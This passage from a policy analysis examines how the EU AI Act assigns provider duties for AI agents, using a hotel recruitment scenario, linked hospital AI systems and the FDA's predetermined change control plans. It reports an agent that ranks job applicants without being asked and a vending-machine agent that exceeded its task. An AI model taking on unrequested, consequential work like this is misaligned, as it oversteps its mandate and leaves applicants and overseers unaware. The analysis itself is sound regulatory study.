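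If the head of human resources tells every recruiter to use a standard prompt for every vacancy, the group has decided on a new purpose, and the case is close to that of the CV-ranking tool. The Act doesn't expressly distinguish between individual use and company policy. Some distinction seems necessary, though, because otherwise a single employee could make the group a provider without its knowledge.

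Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach. Schnurr's other example is a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers by hand. Education is another Annex III area, and an error in a sample solution could make students lose marks for correct answers. Yet few universities would expect to need a conformity assessment because a lecturer used a chatbot to prepare an exam.

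A high threshold also has a drawback. If the recruiters' comparisons don't make the group a provider, and the vendor never intended the assistant for recruitment, nobody has to assess it for that use.

Article 26 doesn't apply either, because it covers only deployers of high-risk systems. It requires them to use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the vendor's instruction not to use it for recruitment binds the group only by contract.

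### The vendor adds planning and tool use

The vendor then updates the assistant so that it can plan several steps, search mailboxes, open files and send messages. Article 25(1) doesn't apply to this change because the vendor is already the provider. The rules on substantial modification also offer little help, because they judge changes against an initial conformity assessment, which the assistant never had. Annex III doesn't list planning or tool use, so the assistant could become a much more autonomous agent without becoming high-risk.

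The change may matter more for the company that makes the underlying model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk. If it is, its maker has additional risk-management duties, which cover the model's use in agents. These duties apply whether or not the hotel group's assistant is high-risk.

For the vendor, an agent's ability to choose its own steps mainly changes what customers can foreseeably do with the product. An assistant that only writes text can summarise a CV, while an agent with access to mailboxes and calendars can collect applications, choose between them and invite people to interviews. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, these foreseeable uses could help make the agent high-risk.

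### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original due date of 2 February. Paragraph 12 applies if the vendor presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would then treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses and classify the system as high-risk, particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

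A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. The vendor has to describe any limits clearly, specifically and consistently across all its materials, including contracts, instructions and advertising.

DLA Piper reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and says it may set a demanding standard. Many vendors explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

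If the hotel group's vendor sold its agent as suitable for "every task in every department", the agent would be high-risk from the start under paragraph 12, and the vendor would have to assess it before sale. The group would be an ordinary deployer with duties under Article 26. Article 25(1)(c) would not apply, because it covers only systems that are not already high-risk.

The probable results for the four versions are as follows, assuming that the company policy in the second version is what turns staff use into a new purpose:

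| Version | Vendor consistently excludes recruitment | Vendor markets the assistant for any office task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group builds a CV-ranking tool | Group is the provider under point (c) | Vendor is the provider of the assistant, group of its own tool |
| Recruiters compare candidates | Group is the provider if this is company policy; otherwise probably nobody has to assess this use | Vendor is the provider of a high-risk system |
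| Vendor adds planning and tool use | Vendor is the provider, but the system is not high-risk | Vendor is the provider of a high-risk system |
| Agent ranks applicants unasked | Unsettled | Vendor is the provider of a high-risk system |

It makes some sense to shift responsibility to the vendor, because the vendor knows the product better than a hotel group does and one assessment by the vendor could replace hundreds by its customers. Shifting responsibility also prevents a vendor from advertising to recruiters while leaving compliance to them.

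But the vendor can avoid this responsibility by consistently excluding recruitment, and the same exclusion would probably release it from the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2). If it excludes no high-risk uses, it may have to assess one assistant for recruitment, credit, education and other fields. Many vendors will presumably prefer to sell a general assistant with a careful list of exclusions and a separate, assessed product for recruiters.

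Excluding recruitment also changes the legal status of what employees do, although the risk to applicants stays the same. Paragraph 10 of the draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use outside the intended purpose. A recruiter who compares candidates with the assistant is therefore misusing it if the vendor excludes recruitment everywhere, but if the vendor says nothing about recruitment, the recruiter is using it for a purpose the Commission attributes to the vendor.

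Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation was due to close on 23 July, and the final guidelines were planned for the end of 2026. The Commission had apparently not adopted them by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

The draft also says that the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will explain in more detail when the three situations in Article 25(1) may arise. The Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned, but the Commission has apparently not published a draft of them. The hotel group therefore doesn't yet know whether its recruiters' habits could make it a provider.

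### The agent ranks applicants unasked

Suppose all the vendor's materials exclude recruitment as a use. In April, a hotel manager asks the agent to get the hotel ready for the summer season. The agent reads last year's rota and works out that the hotel is 12 people short. It searches the shared mailboxes, finds 90 job applications, ranks them and drafts invitations to the top 12. The manager had expected a cleaning schedule and orders for supplies, but is pleased with the list and sends the invitations.

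*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a less serious example of an agent exceeding its task. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with the job of stocking it, setting prices and making a profit. At one point Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Newer agents are much more capable, but this doesn't necessarily keep them within their task. An agent that understands a rota well may be more likely to notice that the hotel needs staff and to start sorting applications.

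A purpose-built system that ranked the 90 applicants would clearly have been high-risk. Schnurr objects that point (c) is "not well-suited" to an agent whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour rather than from a deliberate decision to deploy it in that field. Point (c) applies only if someone changes the intended purpose, and in this case it is hard to say who did.

The hotel group benefited from the ranking, but it had connected the mailboxes so that employees could find documents. Giving an agent access to data does not in itself give it a purpose. Otherwise, every company whose agent could open a folder of CVs might become a provider of high-risk AI. The group's position would be worse if it found out what the agent had done and let it continue. If managers came to rely on the agent's lists every summer, the group would have adopted recruitment as a purpose, and point (c)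 would fit fairly well.

The vendor designed the agent to choose its own intermediate steps and could foresee that some would involve personal data. *Mind The Gap* argues on similar grounds that the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose is flawed, because agents generate new paths to an objective while they run. But paragraph 12 concerns how the vendor describes and markets its product. A vendor that excludes recruitment in every document could apparently satisfy it even if the agent can still rank applicants.

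Under the draft guidelines' "material influence" test, the ranking would be the kind of activity that is high-risk under the Act, because it affected who got an interview. DLA Piper thinks the guidelines as a whole give more weight to a system's actual effect on individuals and less to its stated purpose. This helps to determine whether the agent's activity is high-risk, but not who has to assess it. Arthur Cox reads the draft as saying that an agentic system should be assessed as a whole, but that doesn't settle whose purpose the ranking served either, since the manager had only asked for help with the summer season.

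Schnurr wants the Commission to say whether point (c) can cover such emergent purposes and how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company using it. One solution would be to require a vendor that excludes a high-risk use to take reasonable technical steps to stop the agent from taking up that use by itself. The vendor could, for example, block tools that rank people or change the status of an application. If the group removed the block, it would be much easier to conclude that the group had changed the agent's purpose.

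Relying on the model to refuse would be risky. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office agents that could list, read and write files. In 1,020 results from harmless control tasks set in high-risk contexts, the agents refused only five times. Customers generally want agents to do harmless tasks, but the result suggests that a sensitive context alone won't make an agent stop.

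The hotel group can also reduce the risk. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends mapping an agent's actions and access and making controls and records part of the live system. The group could block the agent's access to the applications mailbox, but it would have to check other places too, since some applicants send CVs directly to hotel managers.

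### The Future Society's division of duties

The Future Society's 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* covers how responsibility is divided between the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. It groups its proposals under risk assessment, transparency, technical controls and human oversight. Staes-Polet presented the work in April 2025, shortly before publication, and argued that all three need to take measures suited to their expertise, resources and information.

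To identify risks, the model provider would map general ways in which an agent could cause harm. The system provider would turn these into more specific scenarios, and the deployer would do something simpler, such as fill in a form. In the hotel example, the model provider might identify a tendency to take on work that nobody requested. The system provider would consider what this tendency could lead to in an agent with access to mailboxes, and the hotel group would report which mailboxes contain job applications.

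Staes-Polet places particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most resources and technical expertise. This would help with ranking that nobody asked for, since a model provider can test and train the model to stay within its task, and the provider's duties don't depend on how the vendor describes the assistant. But the model provider can't know that a hotel in Salzburg keeps 90 applications in a shared mailbox, so it can't prevent every such case by itself.

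The Future Society's proposals also don't fully solve the classification problem. The Act's detailed duties for system providers and deployers apply mainly when a system is high-risk. If the vendor's exclusion keeps the agent out of that category, the vendor and the group could follow the proposals voluntarily, but most of Chapter III would not oblige them to.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical about dividing duties this way. They argue that agents widen the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that rules based on provider disclosure don't adequately address fragmented responsibility. Even with excellent documentation from the vendor and the model's maker, the hotel group might not learn that its agent ranked 90 people unless someone there checks what the agent did in April.

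## Four hospital systems that pass results to one another

The hotel group's agent came from a single vendor. A hospital may use several AI systems from different vendors, and these can cause a problem together even if each has passed its own conformity assessment. Schnurr describes four systems that a large hospital uses for its surgical patients:

- A **risk scorer** estimates, before the operation, how likely the patient is to die or suffer a major complication within 30 days.
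- An **anaesthesia adviser** monitors vital signs during the operation and suggests how much of the drug to give. It is more cautious with patients whom the risk scorer rates as high-risk.
- A **ward monitor** watches vital signs after the operation and warns staff if the patient deteriorates. It warns earlier for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare nurses false alarms.
- A **bed planner** helps to allocate intensive-care and ward beds and to decide on discharges, partly on the basis of the ward monitor's estimates.

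The hospital's clinical information system carries the results from one system to the next.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only AI devices that their makers may certify themselves are likely to fall outside these rules. Schnurr counts the bed planner as high-risk too, but its vendor might disagree. The European Union's July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. The new definition could exclude a planner that only fills empty beds, but it is unlikely to exclude one that recommends sending patients home.

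The rules for all these devices could still change. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate Commission proposal to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I. If it were adopted, the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

### A permitted update to the risk scorer

In Schnurr's example, the vendor of the risk scorer recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor described this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of the anaesthesia adviser and the ward monitor validated their systems using the old scores.

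The following figures are invented. Suppose the hospital labels patients high-risk if the scorer gives them 15% or more. The ward monitor rates deterioration from 0 to 100 and alerts the nurses at 40 for high-risk patients and at 60 for everyone else. The old scorer tended to overestimate the risk for elderly patients and would have given a 79-year-old woman 18%. The new version gives her 10%, which is closer to the truth, so the hospital labels her low-risk. On the night after her operation, her deterioration score reaches 45 at 1 a.m. and 62 at 4 a.m. The monitor alerts the nurses at 4 a.m., three hours later than it would have with the old label.

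It might seem right to warn later about a patient whose risk is lower than the hospital thought. However, the monitor's vendor chose the threshold of 60 for a low-risk group in which only 2% of patients deteriorated, and her risk is five times that. Suppose the update moves 100 elderly patients like her into the low-risk group, and the monitor warns too late in 10% of deteriorations at the lower threshold and 50% at the higher one:

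| Invented figures per 1,000 patients | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 100 |
| High-risk patients who deteriorate | 30 | 20 |
| Late warnings for high-risk patients | 3 | 2 |
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 900 |
| Low-risk patients who deteriorate | 16 | 26 |
| Late warnings for low-risk patients | 8 | 13 |
| All late warnings | 11 | 15 |

Late warnings rise by about a third, although the risk scorer has improved and nobody has changed the ward monitor. The nurses probably also get fewer false alarms, and some hospitals might accept that trade, but here nobody decided to make it.

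Schnurr writes that the downstream systems may end up operating outside the input range on which their vendors validated them. The monitor can't necessarily detect this by checking its inputs, because it still receives the label "high" or "low", but a different group of patients now gets each label.

The anaesthesia adviser has a similar problem. Patients who scored 10% used to be mostly younger, so the adviser may advise less caution for a frail 79-year-old with that score than its vendor intended. It can partly correct for this because it also receives her blood pressure. The bed planner doesn't use the risk score directly, but if the ward monitor underestimates her risk of deterioration, the planner may assign her intensive-care bed to someone else.

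Article 3(23) doesn't fit this case well, because it concerns a change to an AI system. The scorer changed as planned, and the other three systems didn't change. The four never had an initial assessment as a single system, so it is also hard to treat the update as a change to the whole that such an assessment didn't foresee. Schnurr considers it unclear where the substantial modification lies in such a case, and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever connects their products.

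The ward monitor's vendor could reduce the risk by listing in its instructions for use the scorer versions it has tested the monitor with. The hospital would then delay the update until someone had repeated the tests, but elderly patients would keep getting inaccurate scores in the meantime. The hospital and the monitor's vendor would also need to know that an update is coming, and Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies should notify each other of modifications.

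The hospital could also run last year's patient data through both versions of the scorer and count the late warnings from each. It is better placed to do this than any vendor because it has the data from all four systems.

### An agent that chooses among the systems

Suppose the hospital replaces the fixed links with an AI agent. The hospital tells the agent to coordinate each patient's care and lets it decide which of the four systems to consult, when, and what to pass on.

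The fixed pathway has three links: from the risk scorer to the anaesthesia adviser, from the scorer to the ward monitor, and from the monitor to the bed planner. The agent can pass any system's result to any other, which gives 12 possible links. An assessor could test these one by one, but it is harder to test what the agent might do with the information on the way. It might reuse a score from before the patient's heart attack, or summarise 18% as "moderate risk" in a message to the monitor.

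The agent also influences which patients each system is used on. In the invented example, the monitor's vendor validated it on all surgical patients, about 5% of whom deteriorate. If monitoring equipment is short and the agent enrols only patients whose notes look worrying, 15% of those monitored might deteriorate. The vendor's published rates of false alarms and late warnings may then not apply, because they depend on which patients are monitored. The agent might also leave out a patient who needed the monitor, and no test of the monitor would reveal this.

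If the links between the systems were fixed, the hospital could compare results before and after the scorer's update. An agent's choices can change from one week to the next without any update, so there may be no clear date for a before-and-after comparison. An assessor would have to test the agent and the four systems together on whole patient histories, and the result would hold only for the versions tested. If all five vendors released an update every quarter, the hospital would have a new combination about 20 times a year.

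### Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification (section IV.2.3 of the Annex III document) covers cases where several AI systems form part of a more complex one. If their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats the combination as a single AI system for classification. A module that would be exempt by itself, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, loses that exemption if the overall system influences key aspects of the decision.

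The rule also covers agents that interact "through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to that purpose. A tool that translates the hospital's canteen menu would be excluded, even if the same agent could call it.

The rule applies less clearly to the hospital pathway than to the recruitment agent. Paragraph 75 is in the part of the draft about Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III (paragraph 69). Medical devices usually become high-risk under Article 6(1) instead. The rule would apply directly if the hospital also used its agent to triage emergency patients, which is an Annex III use. An authority could apply it to the surgical pathway only by analogy.

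Even then, the rule would change little for devices that are already high-risk. The hospital's problem is that nobody has assessed the four systems in combination, and paragraph 75 doesn't specify who should.

### Who would provide and assess the whole

Because the provider defines the intended purpose, the combined-configuration rule works best when one company has defined a purpose for the whole.

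If a company sold an agent specifically for coordinating surgical care with these four systems, the company would be the provider. It would need technical information from the four vendors, and its written agreements with them under Article 25 should secure that information.

If the hospital's IT department instead licenses a general-purpose agent, connects it to the four systems and writes its instructions, the hospital is arguably the provider of the combination, like the hotel group with its CV-ranking tool. It would then need a conformity assessment for a product it may regard as office automation.

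The case for treating the hospital as the provider is weaker if the hospital only sets up the fixed links. The vendor designed the ward monitor to receive a risk class, so a hospital that supplies one is using the monitor as intended. The combination of systems may then have no provider, and nobody would have to assess it as a whole.

If the combination needs an outside assessment, a notified body would presumably carry it out, since the combination would probably count as a medical device. But the notified bodies that certified the separate devices may each have examined only one vendor's file. To assess the whole, a body would need all four files, the agent's documentation and realistic patient data. The vendors may regard much of their documentation as a trade secret, and the hospital's contracts may entitle it only to the instructions for use.

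### The duty to analyse interactions

The Act does address interactions after sale. Article 72(2) requires post-market monitoring to include, "where relevant", an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page adds "other devices and software". That addition matters in the hospital because the clinical information system may not be AI but can still distort a result, for instance by rounding 14.6% up to 15% and so classifying a patient as high-risk.

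The duty is clearly relevant to the ward monitor, which sets its thresholds by another system's output. Its vendor could track how many patients arrive with each label. In the invented example, the high-risk share falls from 20% to 10% when the hospital installs the update. A monthly check would show this without help from the risk scorer's vendor, but the ward monitor's vendor would need access to the hospital's data. Under Article 72(4), makers of medical devices can include this analysis in the monitoring plan they already have under device law, if the level of protection is equivalent.

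The risk scorer's vendor is less likely to find the problem. It would compare its scores with what happened to patients within 30 days and conclude that the update worked. It may not know that a ward monitor uses its scores.

Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, criticises Article 72(2) for operating within a "single-provider frame" in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila. Each provider analyses the interactions its own system encounters, but the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings when several systems cause harm together. Nugteren sees the same problem in incident reporting, where each provider reports what is in its own logs and no authority gets a full account of the incident. If the 79-year-old woman died, the ward monitor's vendor could truthfully report that the monitor had alerted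 the nurses at the threshold set for low-risk patients.

Sharing logs wouldn't necessarily make the cause obvious. Nugteren cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which AI models identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the decisive step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were uncertain in 15% to 30% of cases. Today's models would probably do better. But the study looked for an agent that had caused the failure, whereas in the hospital example every system did what its vendor designed it to do.

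### Agents from different vendors

The hospital's engineers had to build the fixed links, so someone knew about them. Connection protocols make links much easier to add. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google developed and the Linux Foundation took on in 2025, lets agents from different vendors exchange messages and hand tasks to each other. With such protocols, the hospital's agent could consult another company's scheduling agent, which might consult others that the hospital doesn't know about.

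A protocol can ensure that a message arrives in a format the other system can read, but not that its contents have the same meaning in both systems. The ward monitor would receive a correctly formatted "low-risk" label both before and after the update.

The protocols also affect which risks a provider has to foresee under Article 9. Nugteren points out that providers can't test their product with every possible partner, but that interaction risks become harder to call unforeseeable as such connections become normal. Nugteren proposes testing kinds of interaction, such as conflicting instructions or a partner with different objectives, and disclosing which interactions nobody has tested. For example, the ward monitor's vendor could feed the monitor risk labels from a deliberately miscalibrated scorer and measure how many warnings come late. The vendor could do this before sale, without knowing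 whose scorer the hospital will buy.

Nugteren would make system providers and deployers mainly responsible for testing in a particular environment, because they can see how the agents are used. This makes sense for a large hospital with its own engineers, but a small clinic may have nobody who can do the tests.

Nugteren cites an experiment to show that safe systems can be dangerous together. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, both now old models, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined and in under 3% when used separately. Nugteren says the failure "emerged solely from interaction", but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* studies deliberate misuse. The brief's other example, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, is closer to the hospital's problem. One sell order set off reactions among several trading algorithms and temporarily wiped out almost $1 trillion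 in market value, although no individual system malfunctioned.

Nugteren welcomes paragraph 75 but notes that it covers only configurations that jointly serve a high-risk purpose, not risks from separately controlled agents when no single configuration has such a purpose. Nugteren therefore asks the Commission to consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy or capability to Annex III, taking into account how far they act on their own initiative and how sensitive their tools are. A general-purpose agent with access to four hospital systems might then be high-risk by itself, and its vendor would have to assess it. The change wouldn't affect the fixed pathway, which contains no agent.

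The brief also recommends that agents carry verifiable identifiers, that providers log their interactions, and that the AI Office supply templates that deployers can use to specify such requirements when they buy a system. Even before the templates exist, the hospital could require each vendor in its contracts to attach a version number to every result and give 60 days' notice of any recalibration. This would probably have prevented the surprise with the risk scorer. But the hospital's agent may also find other agents through a protocol, and these terms wouldn't cover an agent from a company with which the hospital has no contract.

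## Adaptive medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the hospital example, the risk scorer's vendor had described the recalibration in advance, so the update probably needed no new assessment. The AI Act exempts such changes but has no detailed procedure for planning them. The United States has such a procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device, and if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without seeking authorisation again.

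A PCCP would work well for approving updates to an agent in advance, but much less well for the steps the agent chooses while it is running.

### From a discussion paper to section 515C

In the US, medical device manufacturers often need FDA authorisation before they sell a device, and again before they make a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Many others go through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such equivalent.

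A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software every few months could spend much of its time preparing submissions. In April 2019, an FDA discussion paper on AI software proposed a solution, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress added the idea to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, as section 515C. Under that section, a change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) notification nor a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA can require the plan to set performance requirements for the changes and to require notification if the device doesn't function as intended. Section 515C applies to medical devices in general, not only to those with AI.

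FDA's current guidance for AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts set out in its December 2024 guidance of the same title: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

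The guidance is not binding, but the FDA says that deviating from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses intensive-care patients' signals, such as the electrocardiogram and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more unstable patients. The FDA doesn't specify figures, so suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable patients and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

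The **description of modifications** would name the retraining, the expected reduction in false alarms and the two-point limit. The FDA recommends that manufacturers include only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify. They should also state how often they expect to make changes, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA gives three kinds of change that may be suitable:

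- better performance after retraining on the same type of input
- new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or limited new inputs, such as the patient's age
- use for a specific subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA authorised the device

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of the update. The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the version.

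The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up unnoticed, as in the recruitment firm's quarterly retraining.

In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. With fewer false alarms, nurses might respond faster to the real ones. But if detection fell by the full two points, the software would miss another 20 of every 1,000 unstable patients. Three planned changes can occur in only seven combinations, so the manufacturer can consider them all.

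The FDA also describes a version of the alarm software that falls outside the plan. After retraining, the model detects instability as well as before and can also predict its onset. To add prediction to the device's stated uses, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because its plan contains no methods for testing predictions. In another FDA example, the plan includes the change, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission.

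### An authorised device updated under its plan

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, together with a PCCP. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update and how it was tested. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations.

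Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. The software combines the results of both models. If any of the additional information is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation:

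| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

On the 137 thin-slice scans of the quality that Fibresolve is meant for, version 2 identified 23 of the 40 patients with the disease, one more than version 1. The improvements were not statistically significant, but the plan didn't require an improvement, and version 2 easily met the requirements it did set. To meet the original device's endpoints, version 2 had to show that it identified more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly ruled out more than 80% of the others. It also had to show that it was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

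Using both a minimum and a comparison seems sensible. A version that found about four fewer patients than version 1 might still have passed the comparison, because ten points is a generous margin. But it would probably have failed the 30% test, because finding 30 patients out of 83 is too few to rule out chance as the reason the result was above 30%.

Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, so the study couldn't show whether version 2 does worse on patients from other hospitals. If IMVARIA also used these patients to choose between versions 3, 4 and 5, each update would increase the risk of selecting software that happens to suit them. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this.

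### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. They found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

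The researchers also found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. The missing parts may well be in the manufacturers' confidential files, since the FDA lets them withhold trade secrets from public summaries. Even so, a hospital that buys one of these devices may not know which changes to expect.

About three quarters of the plans described how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions for use, and 33% used notifications in the software itself, which doctors are more likely to see.

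These figures don't show what changes the 43 plans cover. The FDA's examples and Fibresolve suggest mostly retraining, additional inputs and compatibility with more equipment, but these are few examples to generalise from. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that the barriers remain unidentified. One plausible barrier is that a manufacturer has to know which updates it will want, and how it will test them, before it has sold the first version. This would be even harder for the provider of an agent, because several successors to the agent's underlying model may be released within a year.

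### Significant changes under EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of section 515C. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes change control under the Regulation as mainly a matter for the manufacturer's quality management system and its notified body. For the riskiest devices, the notified body has to approve changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. It can approve a minor update quickly, but the manufacturer still has to request approval each time.

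The best-known European guidance on changes to medical software, MDCG 2020-3 Rev.1, covers only what counts as a significant change under Article 120 of the Regulation. That article lets manufacturers keep selling certain devices with certificates under the old directives for a transitional period, provided that they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities. According to Schnurr, the document contains a decision flowchart and specific examples of significant and non-significant software changes.

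Schnurr's proposed lists of substantial changes under the AI Act could draw on these examples, but the answers may not apply there. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the document applies only to devices with old certificates and that the Regulation has no direct equivalent of substantial modification.

The rule for old certificates is more like the AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market, which also ends when the design changes significantly. Both rules determine how long a product can stay under an earlier regime, and were not written to specify which updates a manufacturer may plan and test in advance.

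### The overlap with the AI Act

From August 2028, a manufacturer that updates the hospital's ward monitor will have to consider both laws, which will often but not always lead to the same answer. An update that stopped the monitor from recording which risk label it had received could breach the AI Act's logging requirement even if the alarms stayed the same. A new material for the monitor's skin sensors might cause a rash, which matters under device law but has nothing to do with the AI.

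In June 2025, the Coordination Group and the AI Board, in which the member states coordinate on the AI Act, jointly published MDCG 2025-6, question-and-answer guidance on how the two laws apply together. It predates the Digital Omnibus, so it doesn't cover the later starting date or the amended rules on conformity assessment.

The Omnibus kept the exemption for pre-determined changes. It also added continuing surveillance, which should help with devices that have a change plan, because the notified body can return and check whether the manufacturer followed the plan. But somebody first has to judge whether the plan is specific enough, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the AI Act doesn't specify how much detail the plan must contain.

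EU authorities could borrow from the principles that the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator jointly published in 2023, which require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. The EU was not a party to these principles, so a manufacturer that prepares a single plan for the US and the EU might find that the FDA accepts it while its notified body wants more detail.

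The Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I. If legislators adopted this proposal, the AI Act's exemption would no longer apply to devices directly. Whether a manufacturer could have changes approved in advance would then depend on the revised device rules and any AI requirements legislators added to them. A company designing a device for sale in 2029 therefore can't yet be sure which law its change plan will have to satisfy.

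The comparison with the US has a more basic weakness for the recruitment agent, because a firm that assesses its own agent also approves its own list of future changes. In the US, the FDA reviews a PCCP before the manufacturer can use it, and can authorise the device without the plan if the plan isn't good enough.

### Which parts an agent could use

Suppose a company sells the hospital an agent that decides which of the four surgical systems to consult for each patient. For deliberate updates, the company could use a plan much like Fibresolve's. Before installing a new language model, it could run the old and new versions on 1,000 stored patient histories and count the late warnings. The plan would set a maximum number of late warnings and a limit on how much worse the new version may be than the original. These criteria don't depend on the order in which the agent consults the systems.

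A plan could also help with an agent that saves notes from one run to the next. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on those changes. It recommends that manufacturers discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them. Devices that update themselves this way have been rare. When the FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning that their algorithms couldn't adapt by themselves.

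The company could apply the same idea to the agent's memory. The program would hold back new notes during the week. On Sunday, it would load them into a copy of the agent, run the 1,000 histories, and release the notes only if the results stayed within the limits. The agent would learn more slowly, and the test could miss problems that don't occur in the stored histories. But any behavioural drift caused by the notes would happen in weekly steps, each with a date and a test result.

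Rollback carries over to agents less completely. In its guidance, the FDA only asks manufacturers to consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. If an update made Fibresolve worse, IMVARIA could restore the old version and doctors could have the affected scans analysed again. The hospital agent's company could restore an earlier version just as easily, but by then the agent might have left a patient off the ward monitor for a night. The rollback would come too late for that patient, as it would for the applicants whom the recruitment agent had marked down.

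Monitoring also carries over to agents, but it has to cover more than updates. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for different updates and detect changes in performance for particular groups of patients. If Fibresolve makes more errors after an update, the update is the likely cause. An agent can behave differently from one night to the next with the same version installed, so its manufacturer also has to record which systems it consulted and what it passed between them.

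### Why new sequences don't fit a change plan

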